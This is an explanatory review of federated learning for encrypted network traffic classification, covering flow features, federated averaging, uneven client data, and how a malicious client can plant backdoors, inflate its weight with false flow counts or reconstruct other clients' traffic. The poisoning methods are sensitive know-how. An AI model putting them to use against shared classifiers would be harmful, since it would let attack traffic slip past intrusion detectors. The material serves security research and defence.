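# Federated network traffic classification as a test setting for backdoor attacks

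## Traffic classification, federated learning and backdoors

Network traffic classification is the task of inferring from a network's packets which application, service, type of device or, in security work, kind of attack produced them. A traffic classifier is a model that does this automatically, usually after learning from traffic whose origin is already known. Federated learning lets several networks train one such model together without sharing their traffic. However, a dishonest participant can train a backdoor into the shared model, so that traffic with a pattern the participant chose gets a false label while other traffic gets the right one. This helps an attacker because, as Nazzal, Aljaafari and colleagues (2023) point out in *Genetic Algorithm-Based Dynamic Backdoor Attack on Federated Learning-Based Network Traffic Classification*, an attack that passes for legitimate traffic gets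 past the firewalls and detectors that rely on the classifier.

### What the classifiers are for

Network operators rarely control the devices on their networks, so they have to work out what each device is sending from the traffic in transit. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) lists several reasons to do this. Operators can give priority to video calls, which suffer from delays that file downloads tolerate, and can plan capacity by tracking which applications are growing. Companies look for unauthorised applications, and providers look for uses that their terms forbid. Classifiers also serve as intrusion detectors, which label traffic as benign or malicious and sometimes split the malicious class by type of attack. The harm from an error varies widely between these uses, from the nuisance of a call that loses its priority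 to the potentially serious damage from a missed intrusion.

Traffic classifiers usually label flows, where a flow is the set of packets exchanged between two endpoints in one connection. In practice, a measuring device groups packets that have the same two IP addresses, two port numbers and transport protocol. It closes the record when the connection ends or when no packets arrive for a set time, typically 15 to 30 seconds on a busy network. It also cuts off very long flows. An evening of video can therefore be split into several flows, some of which will lack the opening packets that a classifier may depend on.

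### How encryption changed the task

For a long time, operators could identify an application by its port number, the header field that directs a packet to a particular service on the receiving machine, such as mail or the web. Pekár and colleagues describe how this became unreliable as applications began to choose ports dynamically and many moved onto HTTPS, so that quite different services now use the same port. IP addresses also became much less useful once cloud providers put unrelated services behind a single address. Operators turned to deep packet inspection, which requires readable packet contents (the payload) because it searches them for byte patterns that identify a protocol.

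TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections and turns HTTP into HTTPS, removed most of them in steps. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps. TLS 1.2 hides the payload but leaves readable much of the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. An observer can see the server's name and certificate. TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate and everything else that follows the server's first reply. QUIC is a newer transport protocol that carries HTTP/3, the latest version of HTTP. It has built-in encryption and also hides most of the control information that the older transport protocol, TCP, sends in the open.

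Very little web traffic is still unencrypted. *A Browser's Perspective* (Mansfeld and Inden, 2026) reported in July that about 89% of page loads in desktop Firefox use HTTPS and only about 5% are plain HTTP to public sites; the rest go to local addresses. *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (TechnologyChecker, 2026), which draws on data from the network company Cloudflare, puts HTTPS at 95.1% of requests, and TLS 1.3 and QUIC together at 93.9% of web traffic. TLS 1.2 is also becoming less common among websites. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) counted 576,464 popular sites that negotiated TLS 1.3 and 70,395 that negotiated TLS 1.2. HTTP/3, which runs over QUIC, made up 20.2% of requests in Cloudflare's data for the third quarter of 2026, down from 23.0% a year earlier, so most web traffic still runs over TCP.

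The server name, a very informative field, has stayed readable through all this because the browser sends it in its first message, before encryption begins. Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) is meant to hide it. The browser encrypts its real first message and places it inside an outer one that names only the hosting provider. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards, published ECH as a proposed standard in March 2026. Rescorla, Oku and colleagues warn in *RFC 9849* that ECH does not conceal a site's identity on its own, because an unencrypted DNS lookup or a distinctive IP address can still reveal it.

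Measured ECH adoption is much higher by site than by connection. Helme found a published ECH configuration at 199,959 of 819,002 sites, about a quarter. Mansfeld and Inden report that Firefox negotiates real ECH in only about 0.3% of TLS handshakes and 1.4% of HTTP/3 connections. Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues, in *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, traced 99.99% of the deployments in their scan of 13.4 million domains to Cloudflare, which had switched the feature on by default for customers on its free plan. Many of these sites may draw little traffic, which could explain part of the gap. Hajda and colleagues also explain that browsers insert a decoy ECH field when they have no real one to send, so finding the field in captured packets does not show that a connection used real ECH.

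An observer can still read the server name on nearly every web connection, so a researcher who motivates a new classifier with ECH is mostly preparing for traffic that is still rare. The name identifies a host, but not what the user is doing there or whether the device is infected. The table condenses Guan and colleagues' comparison of what a passive observer can read.

| Information | Plain HTTP | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 | TLS 1.3 with ECH | QUIC without ECH |
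|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and page contents | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Server name | yes, in the request | yes | yes | outer name only | yes, with keys that anyone can derive |
| Server certificate | none sent | yes, in a full handshake | no | no | no |
| IP addresses | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Packet length, direction, order and timing | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Modern classifiers depend heavily on the last row because encryption hides a message's content but not its size, timing or direction.

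### Three ways to present a flow to a model

*The Colossus with Feet of Clay* (2026), a critique of encrypted traffic classifiers, groups earlier work mainly by input type: flow statistics, packet sequences or raw bytes. The classifier in *Traffic-CBM* (2026) uses all three.

Flow statistics reduce a whole flow to a fixed list of numbers, such as the packet count, the average and spread of packet lengths, the total bytes and the typical gap between packets. They take little computation and are surprisingly informative. For example, Pekár and colleagues note that bulk transfers and streaming video fill packets close to the maximum size, while a remote login sends small packets that follow the user's typing. They also note that packet sizes are fairly stable from one network to another. Timing is less stable because congestion and queues along the path distort it.

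A packet sequence keeps the order of packets, which statistics discard. *Traffic-CBM* records seven numbers for each of the first packets in a flow: its length, the gap since the previous packet, its direction, its TCP flags, the lengths of its payload and header, and the TCP window size. Such details can help identify a service even when its traffic is encrypted. In *Taming Volatility*, Jozsa, Hynek and Pekar (2025) trained a classifier to tell seven QUIC services apart using both statistics and details of the first 30 packets. The most influential of their 283 features was the size of an early packet from the server. They attribute this to the packet often carrying the server's certificate. QUIC hides the certificate's contents but not its size, which differs between services.

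Raw bytes are the packets themselves, or a slice of them, including both headers and encrypted payload. *Traffic-CBM* takes a fixed window of bytes from each of the first five packets. Other designs treat the flow as one string and keep the beginning; 784 bytes is a common length among the studies surveyed in *SoK* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025). Researchers disagree about what a model can learn from these bytes. Many have assumed that ciphers leave faint patterns in the encrypted payload, but Wickramasinghe and colleagues object that TLS 1.3 guarantees that nothing about a ciphertext is learnable except its length. If they are right, a model that does well on raw bytes from modern traffic must be relying on the unencrypted parts, which include addresses and ports that may identify a particular machine in the dataset instead of an application. Guan and colleagues remove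 addresses, ports and server names for this reason.

### Several networks, one model

In federated learning, several participants, called clients, train one model together under the coordination of a central server, and each client keeps its raw data local. *Federated Learning for 6G* (Ben Driss, Sabir and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar definition. A client here might be a home gateway, an organisation's router or a phone. The server combines the clients' models into a single global model, which all of them then use. Keeping the data local appeals to network operators because traffic records expose what people do online and, as Nazzal and colleagues add, where a network is vulnerable. However, a model can still carry traces of its training data, and the server cannot check what a client trained on because it never sees the data.

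The clients' data will also differ, often by a lot. Suppose a student residence and an accounting firm join the same federation. In the residence, 60% of flows come from YouTube, 30% from Discord and 10% from Google's web services. At the firm, 85% come from Google's web services and 15% from Spotify. Samples are independent and identically distributed (IID) when each is drawn independently from the same distribution. These two datasets come from different distributions, so machine learning researchers call them non-IID. Data can also be non-IID when both networks use the same service but its flows look different, for instance because one network is behind a congested link that lengthens the gaps between packets.

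Real networks normally differ in this way. Jozsa and colleagues worked with traffic from 14 organisations on CESNET, the Czech research network, each with its own mix of services. These differences matter for security because honest clients with unusual traffic will produce unusual models. The firm's model, trained without Discord traffic, would look odd next to the residence's, and a server that treats every outlier as an attacker would exclude the firm even though it had done nothing wrong.

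### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is a behaviour planted during training that makes the model misclassify inputs of the attacker's choosing while it works normally on others. The pattern that activates it is the trigger, and the class that the attacker wants to see is the target class. Nazzal and colleagues write the two requirements as equations. Let φ₀ be an honestly trained model and φ its backdoored counterpart. For an ordinary flow x,

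φ(x) = φ₀(x),

and for x_t, a flow that contains the trigger,

φ(x_t) = y_t,

where y_t is the target class. The first equation describes an aim more than a fact, as two separately trained models will disagree on some flows in any case. An attacker needs the difference to be small enough to escape notice.

In image recognition, where much of the research on backdoors took place, a trigger can be as simple as a small sticker in the corner of a photograph. In traffic, the trigger depends on the form of the input, and might be an odd value in one of the flow statistics or a particular run of packet lengths. Unlike most image inputs, the numbers that reach a traffic model constrain one another because they are calculated from packets. For example, no real flow has an average packet length above its maximum. A feature-space trigger is written directly into these numbers, so it may describe a flow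 that no computer could send. A traffic-space trigger consists of changes to packets or connections that a sender can really make. Success with a feature-space trigger shows that the model can learn the association, but not whether anyone could exploit it on a live network.

Three other attacks are easy to confuse with a backdoor. In label flipping the attacker leaves the training flows as they are and changes their labels, say from port scan to benign. If this works, the model misses port scans in general, whoever runs them, and anyone who tests it on port scans will find out. A backdoored model can pass the same test, because its error appears only with the trigger. The confusion is understandable, since many backdoor attackers falsify labels too, attaching the false label to flows that carry the trigger. (In clean-label poisoning the attacker can alter the training inputs but not the labels.)

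Untargeted poisoning aims to reduce the model's overall accuracy, whereas an attacker planting a backdoor would see a drop in accuracy as a risk of discovery.

In an evasion attack, the attacker does not interfere with training but looks for a change to the input that makes a finished model misclassify it. Nazzal and colleagues observe that earlier attacks on traffic classifiers were mainly evasion attacks. Evasion and backdoors are especially easy to confuse with traffic, because in both cases someone alters flows to obtain a false label. They differ in whether the attacker created the weakness by interfering with training, and determining that requires a comparison with an honestly trained model.

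### Measuring the attack and its side effects

The standard measure of a backdoor's effect is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = (triggered test flows that the model puts in the target class) ÷ (all triggered test flows)

Suppose the target class is benign, and a tester adds the trigger to 200 flows from other classes. If the backdoored model labels 150 of them benign, the attack success rate is 150 ÷ 200, or 75%. The tester excludes benign flows because the attack would get credit for those the model labels correctly.

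Even so, 75% overstates the trigger's effect if the model was already making some of these mistakes. If the model calls 30 of the same 200 flows benign without the trigger, the baseline is 15% and the trigger's net effect is 120 flows, or 60 percentage points. Nazzal and colleagues do not subtract this baseline in their definition. Subtracting it makes little difference for a model that rarely errs, but the baseline can make up a large part of the reported success for a weak model or for classes that the model often confuses.

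Testing the 200 triggered flows on an unpoisoned model helps to separate the backdoor's effect from evasion. If that model labels 90 of them (45%) benign, then the trigger already disguised the traffic fairly well without a backdoor, and the poisoning added only 30 of the 75 percentage points.

The side effects show up in main-task accuracy, the share of ordinary, untriggered inputs that the model labels correctly. Nazzal and colleagues measure the drop as

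accuracy drop = acc(φ₀) − acc(φ),

with both models tested on the same ordinary flows. If the honest model scores 95% and the backdoored one 94%, the drop is one percentage point. They specify benign training data for this comparison, though flows that neither model has seen give a better idea of how each would behave in use.

When some classes are rare, a small drop in accuracy can mean that a model has become much worse at detecting one of them. Suppose a test set of 10,000 flows includes 100 port scans. If a model that used to catch every scan now misses half of them, and nothing else changes, its accuracy falls by only half a percentage point.

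## How clients train one traffic classifier together

The members of a federation must agree on the model's input format and the classes it can predict before training. Each client then captures its own traffic, converts it into vectors and labels them before the training rounds begin. An attacker who joins as a client takes part in all of these steps.

### Turning traffic into vectors

*Mitigating adversarial attacks in federated learning based network traffic classification applications* (Ariffin et al., 2025) describes the procedure for clients that are firewalls or gateway routers. These devices already forward their organisation's traffic, so they can save copies of the packets. The client removes each packet's source and destination IP addresses and its Ethernet header, which matters only on the local link. It cuts or pads the rest to 740 bytes, about half the size of the largest packet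 an Ethernet link normally carries. It then scales each byte's value, so the packet becomes a vector of 740 numbers.

Clients remove the addresses because a model can otherwise use them as a shortcut. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, trained a decision tree on only the server's address, using a public set of 5G recordings. The tree learned nothing about how the applications behave, yet it scored 0.999 out of 1 on macro-F1, an average over classes that penalises both missed flows and false alarms.

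Less obvious fields can cause the same problem. In an earlier version of their data, Sharma and colleagues found 11,985 rows with a transport protocol number of 0, 99.9% of them in one class. The zeros appeared because one of their preprocessing scripts had failed to read the field. If each client in a federation runs its own preprocessing, an error like this could cause the model to learn to recognise a client instead of a service.

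Clients that use flow statistics need far fewer numbers. For *Feature Suppression and Differential Privacy for Residential Traffic Classification*, Lipcsey-Magyar and Pekar (2026) installed a metering tool on two home gateways and later simulated the federated training on one computer. The tool recorded 80 fields per flow, and the model received 16 of them.

### Agreeing on features and classes

The server can only average models whose parameters mean the same thing, so each position in the feature vector must hold the same quantity at every client. This is easy for bytes or flow statistics, but hard when the features are words found in the traffic. In *A Federated Learning Approach for Mobile Packet Classification*, Bakopoulou, Tillman and Markopoulou (2019) trained models to spot phone packets that request an advertisement or leak personal information. Their features were the parameter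 names that apps put in web requests. Eight people's use of Chrome produced 11,212 such features, and only 370 occurred in everyone's traffic. The clients need a shared list before training starts, but compiling it can reveal what people do online. The researchers reduced this risk by keeping only parameter names, such as "zip", and dropping the values, such as the zip code itself.

The clients also need to scale their features the same way. Suppose each client divides packet counts by the largest count in its own data. If one client's longest flow has 1,000 packets and another's has 100,000, a flow of 500 packets becomes 0.5 at the first and 0.005 at the second, so the model receives very different inputs for the same behaviour. Lipcsey-Magyar and Pekar avoid this with formulas that do not depend on any client's data. For example, they replace a packet count x with log(1 + x) and divide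 the protocol number by 255.

Finally, the clients need the same list of classes, because the model has one output per class. Lipcsey-Magyar and Pekar kept a category only if it had more than 1,000 flows and a share above 0.4% in both homes. Six categories qualified, including web, media and social network traffic. This made the task manageable but removed the awkward case of a class found in only one home.

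### Where the labels come from

Encrypted packets rarely reveal which application sent them, so someone has to label each training flow by other means. Huang and Yang (2026), in *SoK: How Are Flows Labeled?*, audited 13 public datasets and found four kinds of evidence used for labeling: the circumstances of the recording, logs kept on the device, names carried in the packets, and the output of an existing identification tool.

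Researchers can label traffic by running one application at a time and giving its name to every flow they capture. This method is simple, but it also captures background traffic, so flows from Windows itself can be labeled as Skype. Network operators can't use it because they don't control which applications their customers run. Device logs are better evidence because they can show which app opened each connection. A phone could use its logs to label its own traffic, but a router has no access to them.

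Network operators mostly classify traffic by server name, which *One task to rule them all* (2025) describes as the de facto basis for classification. In *CESNET-QUIC22*, Luxemburk, Hynek and colleagues (2023) used probes on the Czech research network to read the name from the opening packet of each QUIC connection. The researchers then matched names to 102 services using a table they built from the services' own documentation and a commercial lookup tool, picking the remaining names by hand. Hynek, Luxemburk and colleagues (2024) did the same in *CESNET-TLS-Year22* for 180 services over a year of TLS traffic.

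A classifier trained on these labels learns to predict them from packet sizes and timing, without the name as input, so it can still work when Encrypted Client Hello hides the name. However, the operator would then also lose its source of new labels, which it will need because services change. Hynek and colleagues recall that when Google's TLS certificates changed size, a classifier trained on older traffic became much less accurate.

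Server names also don't reliably show what a user was doing, because one web page typically loads material from many hosts. When Huang and Yang recorded real website visits and traced every flow to the visit that caused it, only 13.58% of the flows carried a name that matched the visited site's domain. If a federation relied on names alone to identify websites, it would have to discard or mislabel most of the relevant traffic.

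Labelling traffic is even harder on home gateways. Lipcsey-Magyar and Pekar took their labels from nDPI, an open-source packet inspection library, and note that nobody verified them independently. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FedEdge AI-TC*, consider it impractical to label live traffic on a gateway, so their gateways train on unlabelled traffic and the server holds a separate labelled dataset. A malicious gateway therefore has no labels to falsify, but it can still alter its traffic or the parameters it returns.

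### One round of training

The server creates an initial model and sends every client a copy. The model is usually a neural network, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The smaller of the two networks that Lipcsey-Magyar and Pekar tested has 646 parameters. Decision trees are popular for traffic classification, but they do not have matching parameters that a server could average, so Bakopoulou and colleagues switched to a linear model.

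All clients have to start from the same parameters. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, which introduced federated averaging (FedAvg). They trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images, and averaged their parameters. The averaged network fitted the full training set better than either original network when both had started from the same values, but it was useless when they had started from different random values. The shared starting parameters can be random, or the server can first train them on public data, as Wang and colleagues do with three traffic datasets.

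Each client then trains its copy for a set number of epochs (passes over its own data) and returns the new parameters. Lipcsey-Magyar and Pekar used five epochs in each of 20 rounds. Jozsa and colleagues, whose clients were 14 organisations, used ten epochs and started a round every three hours. Their clients had too little traffic at night to train reliably, so each one trained on a buffer of its 6,400 most recent training flows.

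The server combines the results by FedAvg. For each parameter it computes

w = Σₖ (nₖ ÷ n) × wₖ,

where wₖ is the value that client k returned, nₖ is the number of flows it trained on, and n is the total over all clients in the round. Suppose three clients with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 flows return 0.20, 0.50 and −0.40 for one parameter. Their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the new global value is

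0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.1 × (−0.40) = 0.12 + 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.23.

Without the smallest client, the value would have been 0.27 ÷ 0.9 = 0.30, so a client with a tenth of the data moved it by 0.07. The server repeats the calculation for every parameter and sends the new global model to the clients, which start the next round from it.

If each client adjusted the model once using all of its data, this average would equal the result of one adjustment on the pooled data. FedAvg clients make many adjustments before they report, which greatly reduces communication. However, the average no longer has to match the pooled result, and clients with different data change the model in different ways. McMahan and colleagues measured the effect on the digit images, split among 100 clients. A network reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds when every client had a random mix of digits, and in 229 rounds when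 most clients had only two of the ten digits.

### Phones, gateways, organisations and operators

The same procedure can serve very different federations. The table compares four kinds of client in general terms.

| Client | Number in a federation | Traffic it can train on | Who could corrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | thousands or more | one person's apps | its owner, malware, or someone who registers fake phones |
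| Home gateway | hundreds or more | one household's devices | the householder, malware, or the company that manages it |
| Organisation's router | a few to some dozens | all users at a site | an administrator or an intruder |
| Network operator | a few | many sites and households | an employee or an intruder |

Published traffic experiments are near the lower end of these ranges. Bakopoulou and colleagues had at most ten real phone users, and Ariffin and colleagues split one public dataset among six simulated clients. McMahan and colleagues simulated more than 500,000 clients, but their task was predicting the next word in social media posts.

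The operator of a federation that any phone can join has little reason to trust its members. One person can register many fake clients, which is known as a Sybil attack, and the operator may not know who is behind them. McMahan and colleagues saw an advantage in the fact that averaging does not require the sender's identity, so clients could send their parameters through an anonymising network such as Tor. This protects honest users but also makes dishonest ones very hard to exclude.

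Organisations and operators are easier to hold to account because they can know one another and sign contracts, but each has far more influence. If all 14 organisations in the study by Jozsa and colleagues train on full buffers, each has a weight of about 7%, while one phone among 200 with equal amounts of data has a weight of 0.5%. An intruder who takes over one organisation's router gains about as much weight as someone who controls 14 of those phones. Even a router or gateway that follows the rules can learn from traffic shaped by an attacker who controls a device behind it.

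### Sampling clients

With many clients, the server picks a random fraction C of them in each round and averages only their models, so the weights in the formula must add up to one over those clients. McMahan and colleagues found diminishing returns from adding clients to each round. When each client held examples of two digits, one of their networks needed 3,275 rounds to reach 97% accuracy with one client training per round, 664 with ten and 380 with all 100. They used a tenth of the clients per round for most of their experiments. Small federations, such as the one with two homes, can use every client in every round.

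Sampling makes an attacker's participation irregular. If the server picks ten of 100 clients each round, a single malicious client has a 10% chance of selection per round. Over 20 rounds, it takes part twice on average, and the chance that it takes part at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Only honest clients train in the other rounds, which may gradually undo the backdoor. However, when the malicious client is selected, it is one of ten clients instead of one of 100, so its weight in that round's average is about ten times higher than it would be without sampling.

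### When only one client has a class

Suppose only the student residence from the earlier example has Discord traffic. The other clients' models still have an output for Discord, but every flow they train on belongs to another class, so they learn to give Discord a low score. The server then averages the residence's model, which has learned to recognize Discord, with models that have learned never to predict it. If the server samples a tenth of the clients each round, the residence also misses nine rounds in ten on average, and the global model may partly lose its ability to recognize Discord in between.

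Breitholtz, Listo Zec and Johansson (2025), in *Federated Learning with Heterogeneous and Private Label Sets*, studied this problem with images. They gave each client only some of the classes, and all the methods they tested performed substantially worse as the number of classes per client fell. One remedy they propose is to average each class's output parameters only over the clients that have that class, while the layers that all classes share are still averaged over all clients. The method also lets a client keep its list of classes secret from the other clients, though not from the server.

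This remedy weakens security. If only the residence has Discord, its values for the Discord output become the global values unchanged. An attacker who is the only client with some class, or who falsely reports having a class that nobody else has, would therefore control that class's output completely. Plain FedAvg limits the attacker's share of the output, but also the honest residence's.

### What the server can check

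At the end of a round, the server has a list of parameters and a reported flow count from each client. It can check that each list has the right length, measure how far one client's parameters are from the others', and test each client's model if the server has its own labelled traffic. The robust aggregation methods compared in later sections rely on checks of this kind.

Even these checks may be unavailable, because some federations use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined result to the server. They use it because parameters can leak private data. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose inputs record which words a person typed, where the parameters that changed can reveal exactly those words. Secure aggregation prevents this leak by hiding the individual models, so the server cannot compare them.

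The reported number of flows is only a claim. In the worked example, suppose the smallest client reports 10,000 flows instead of its real 1,000. The total rises to 19,000, and the global value becomes

(6,000 × 0.20 + 3,000 × 0.50 + 10,000 × (−0.40)) ÷ 19,000 ≈ −0.07.

One false number has changed the sign of the parameter, although the client trained exactly as before. The server can prevent this by capping the clients' weights or making them equal, but honest clients with a lot of traffic then have less influence on the shared model. An attacker can also get a similar effect by enlarging the parameters it returns.

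The server has no access to the traffic, the labels or the training, and as Ariffin and colleagues note, it has no control over what happens at a client. They propose to partly address this with a security chip in each client that protects fingerprints of its training program and dataset, so that the server can detect changes to either. A matching fingerprint shows that the client has the approved program and the same data as before, but the data could have been false from the start, and an approved program learns from false labels as readily as from true ones.

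## Tests of federated traffic classifiers without an attacker

Researchers usually give four reasons for federating traffic classification. It keeps users' traffic private. It lets companies cooperate without sharing commercially sensitive records. The shared model learns from more kinds of traffic than any one client sees. Clients also save bandwidth by sending parameters instead of traffic.

Most published tests measure how much accuracy a federation loses compared with centralised training, in which one computer trains on everyone's pooled data. This is a sensible first test, since a federation that lost too much accuracy would be pointless. However, a small loss does not show that clients gain anything over training alone, or that the parameters don't reveal their traffic.

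### Early tests on phones and public recordings

In 2019, Bakopoulou and colleagues compared federated training with centralised training and with training a separate model for each user. They divided recorded traffic from 50 Android apps unequally among five simulated users and trained models to detect requests for advertisements. The federated model reached an F1 score of 84%, and the centralised model reached 85%. Four of the five users did better with the federated model than with their own, by one to eight percentage points, and the fifth did one point worse. When the task was to detect leaks of personal information, all five did better with the federated model, one of them by 15 points.

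Leaks were harder to detect in real users' traffic. On packets sent by Chrome on eight people's phones, the federated model scored 84% and the centralised one 92%. For the Facebook app, with ten people, the gap was only one percentage point.

*Internet Traffic Classification with Federated Learning* (Mun and Lee, 2020) presents FLIC, a system for classifying encrypted traffic. FLIC arranges the bytes of a single packet as an image of 4 by 375 pixels and classifies it with a convolutional network, a type of neural network that detects local patterns. Mun and Lee tested it on 16 applications from ISCXVPN2016, a public set of traffic recordings made with and without a VPN. When 32 clients had equal random shares of the data, accuracy was about 2 percentage points lower than with centralised training, and both were above 95%. Accuracy reached 88% when each client had only some of the applications.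 With just two applications per client, FLIC failed to recognise applications with few packets, such as the chat programs AIM and ICQ. The images also included IP addresses and port numbers, so some of FLIC's accuracy may come from recognising particular machines.

### Fourteen organisations on one network

Jozsa and colleagues came much closer to a real federation. They used two weeks of QUIC traffic from CESNET-QUIC22. The public dataset hides IP addresses, so they asked its creators to divide the flows by IP range into 14 sets, each from a different organisation. They kept seven common services: Discord, Instagram, Snapchat, Spotify, YouTube, Google's web services and Facebook's Graph interface.

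The classifier is a neural network with four hidden layers that takes 283 features per flow. Centralised training gave a macro-F1 of 97.5%. More than 99% of the flows that the model labelled Discord or Spotify belonged to those services. It confused Instagram and Facebook more often, probably because they share servers.

In the first federated version, each client trained every three hours on whatever flows had just arrived. The F1 score fell sharply at night, when traffic was low, and some clients never learned a usable model. The researchers tried five ways of combining the clients' models, and all five had this problem. Two were plain FedAvg and FedProx, which penalises a client's model for moving far from the global one during local training. In the other three, FedAdam, FedAdagrad and FedYogi, the server treats the clients' average change as a suggested direction and uses earlier rounds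 to decide how far to move each parameter.

A buffer of 6,400 recent flows at each client made all five methods stable. FedAvg did best, with an F1 of 95.2%, 2.3 points below centralised training. The researchers suspect that the more complex methods reacted too strongly to noise in the clients' updates.

Some of the improvement may come from how they measured it. Without buffers, they tested each round on a fifth of the flows from the same three hours. At night this can be very few flows, so scores could vary by chance. With buffers, they tested on up to 1,828 stored flows per client. They also did not compare the federated model with models that each organisation trained alone. All seven services are common, so a large organisation might have done nearly as well by training alone.

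### Why the division into clients matters

Most other studies create their clients by dividing up a public dataset. *FedETC* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2024) split ISCXVPN2016 among 20 simulated network operators. Its convolutional network reads the first 700 bytes of a session, where a session covers both directions of a connection. To make the clients differ, the researchers sorted the training sessions by class, cut the list into 100 fragments and gave each client five at random. Accuracy at recognising 17 applications was 3.16 points below centralised training, compared with 1.62 points when every client had the same mix of classes. For 12 broader types of traffic, such as chat and streaming, the gaps were 2.37 and 0.8 points. FedETC had a higher average F1 than FLIC, 90% against 87%, mostly because it did better on rare applications. It did worse on some common ones, including Netflix.

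Tian and Yuan (2025), in *HFL-FlowLLM*, built their classifier from a large language model, ChatGLM2-6B. They removed 10 of its 28 layers and replaced its text output with a layer that scores the traffic classes. Clients leave the original parameters unchanged and train small additional matrices, a technique called LoRA. It expresses the change to a large parameter matrix as the product BA of two much smaller ones. If the server averaged the clients' B and A matrices separately, the result would contain products such as B₁A₂, which mix one client's B with another's A. Tian and Yuan instead have the server stack the matrices side by side, which gives exactly

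ΔW = Σₖ pₖBₖAₖ,

where pₖ is client k's share of the data.

One study divided each of five public datasets among ten clients, using random shares drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with a setting that controls how uneven they are. F1 ranged from 88% on malware traffic to 96% on botnet traffic, on average about 13% better than earlier federated traffic classifiers. Performance depended heavily on how evenly the data was divided. On the three datasets tested for this, precision was above 97% with fairly even shares. With very uneven shares, it fell to about 86% on one dataset and to as low as about 64% on the other two.

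The table shows how each study divided its data. The tasks differ too much for the losses to rank the methods.

| Study | Clients | Each client's data | Loss against centralised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakopoulou and colleagues, Chrome | 8 people | that person's packets | 8 points of F1 |
| Mun and Lee | 32 simulated | an equal random share | about 2 points of accuracy |
| Jin and colleagues, applications | 20 simulated | random fragments of a list sorted by class | 3.16 points of accuracy |
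| Tian and Yuan | 10 simulated | random shares of uneven size | no comparison |
| Jozsa and colleagues | 14 organisations | that organisation's flows | 2.3 points of F1 |

Dividing the data by real organisation or person gives better evidence than dividing it at random, because random division removes many of the differences that a federation has to cope with. With equal random shares, every client has a smaller version of the same dataset. Uneven shares change how many Netflix flows a client has, but all the Netflix flows still come from the same recordings. Real organisations differ in their devices, network links and hours of activity as well as in their mix of services. Jozsa and colleagues could discover the night-time problem only because they kept each organisation's flows together and in order. Shuffling the flows among the clients and rounds would have given every client a steady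 supply.

This also matters for research on attacks. If a random division of the data makes the honest clients alike, a defence that singles out unusual clients may look better than it is. Even the 14 organisations probably differ less than clients would in practice, because they share one national network and one labelling method.

### When only one client sees an attack

FedAvg can fail completely on traffic that few clients have, which is where sharing a model should help most. Datta and Imtiaz (2026), in *Class-Competence Aggregation*, simulated five clients that detect denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. One client had 98.8% of the flows from attacks that abuse LDAP, a protocol for looking up directory entries. The federated model distinguished attacks from benign traffic with an F1 of 99.56%, 0.28 points below centralised training. But in classifying attacks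 by type, its F1 for LDAP was 0% in all three runs, compared with 86.66% for centralised training.

As in the earlier Discord example, the cause is that clients with no examples of a class train its output to stay low. The LDAP client had 10.8% of the weight, so the other clients together outweighed it by about eight to one. Datta and Imtiaz changed how the server combines the output layer. For each class, it weights the clients by the F1 scores they report on their own validation data. They added this to a system that already gave poorly performing clients more training and rare classes more weight, and F1 for LDAP rose from 0% to 84.83%. However, a malicious client could report false scores, which is also a weakness of the remedy that Breitholtz and colleagues proposed.

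Mun and Lee had more success with applications that two clients shared. They started with two clients and added two more every ten rounds, each pair with two new applications. Accuracy dropped each time but largely recovered within two rounds, and reached 92%. Federated training can therefore help clients recognise more classes of traffic, but the benefit is least certain for a class that only one client has.

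### What the parameters reveal

Jozsa and colleagues describe their system as private because the flows stay with the organisations, but they did not test what the parameters reveal. In *Can Federated Network Traffic Classification Protect Private Dataset?*, Zhang and Ye investigated this with an attacker who joins as a client. Two honest clients first trained on old public recordings of seven applications. One then replaced its YouTube data with newer private traffic, and the other did the same with Netflix. The attacker had the old recordings and wanted to learn what the new traffic looked like.

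The attacker trained a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into artificial samples, until the global model classified those samples as the target application. The attacker also added them to its own training data, so they influenced the global model in later rounds. Zhang and Ye plotted the samples on a map that places similar ones close together. The artificial samples largely overlapped with the new private traffic and were separate from the old public traffic, which is fairly good evidence that the attacker learned the general characteristics of the private class.

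The evidence that the reconstruction recovered individual samples is weaker. Zhang and Ye report that 476 of 500 artificial Netflix samples and 459 of 500 artificial YouTube samples each matched one to three private samples. They counted a private sample as a match if it was among the 5% most similar to the artificial sample on each of four measures. But some private samples will always be in the top 5% on a measure, even if the reconstruction is poor, so a match shows only that the same private sample ranks among the closest on all four measures, not that it is close. When Zhang and Ye required a private sample to be the best match on all six of their measures, no Netflix sample qualified.

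Their attacker also had an easy target because there were only two honest clients and the attacker knew which classes had new data. Accuracy dropped noticeably when the attack began, which could have alerted the server.

The privacy argument is therefore only partly right. Federation keeps the packets with the client, but other members may still learn what its traffic looks like. This matters most when only one client supplies data for a class. If a company trains the shared model to recognise its in-house application, a competitor in the federation may be able to learn how that application behaves.

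Federations can also disclose commercial information by design. When a FLIC client encounters a new application, it sends the application's name to the server, which adds it to the list that all clients download. In Datta and Imtiaz's method, the scores reported to the server reveal which attacks each client sees.

The server could learn more than this from the updates. Lipcsey-Magyar and Pekar point out that FedPacket, a later version of the mobile packet study, showed that a server could infer clients' features while following the protocol. In their own experiment, they tested whether an attacker could tell from the finished model if a particular flow had been in its training data. The attacks did almost no better than guessing, but the experiment did not cover the updates a server receives each round.

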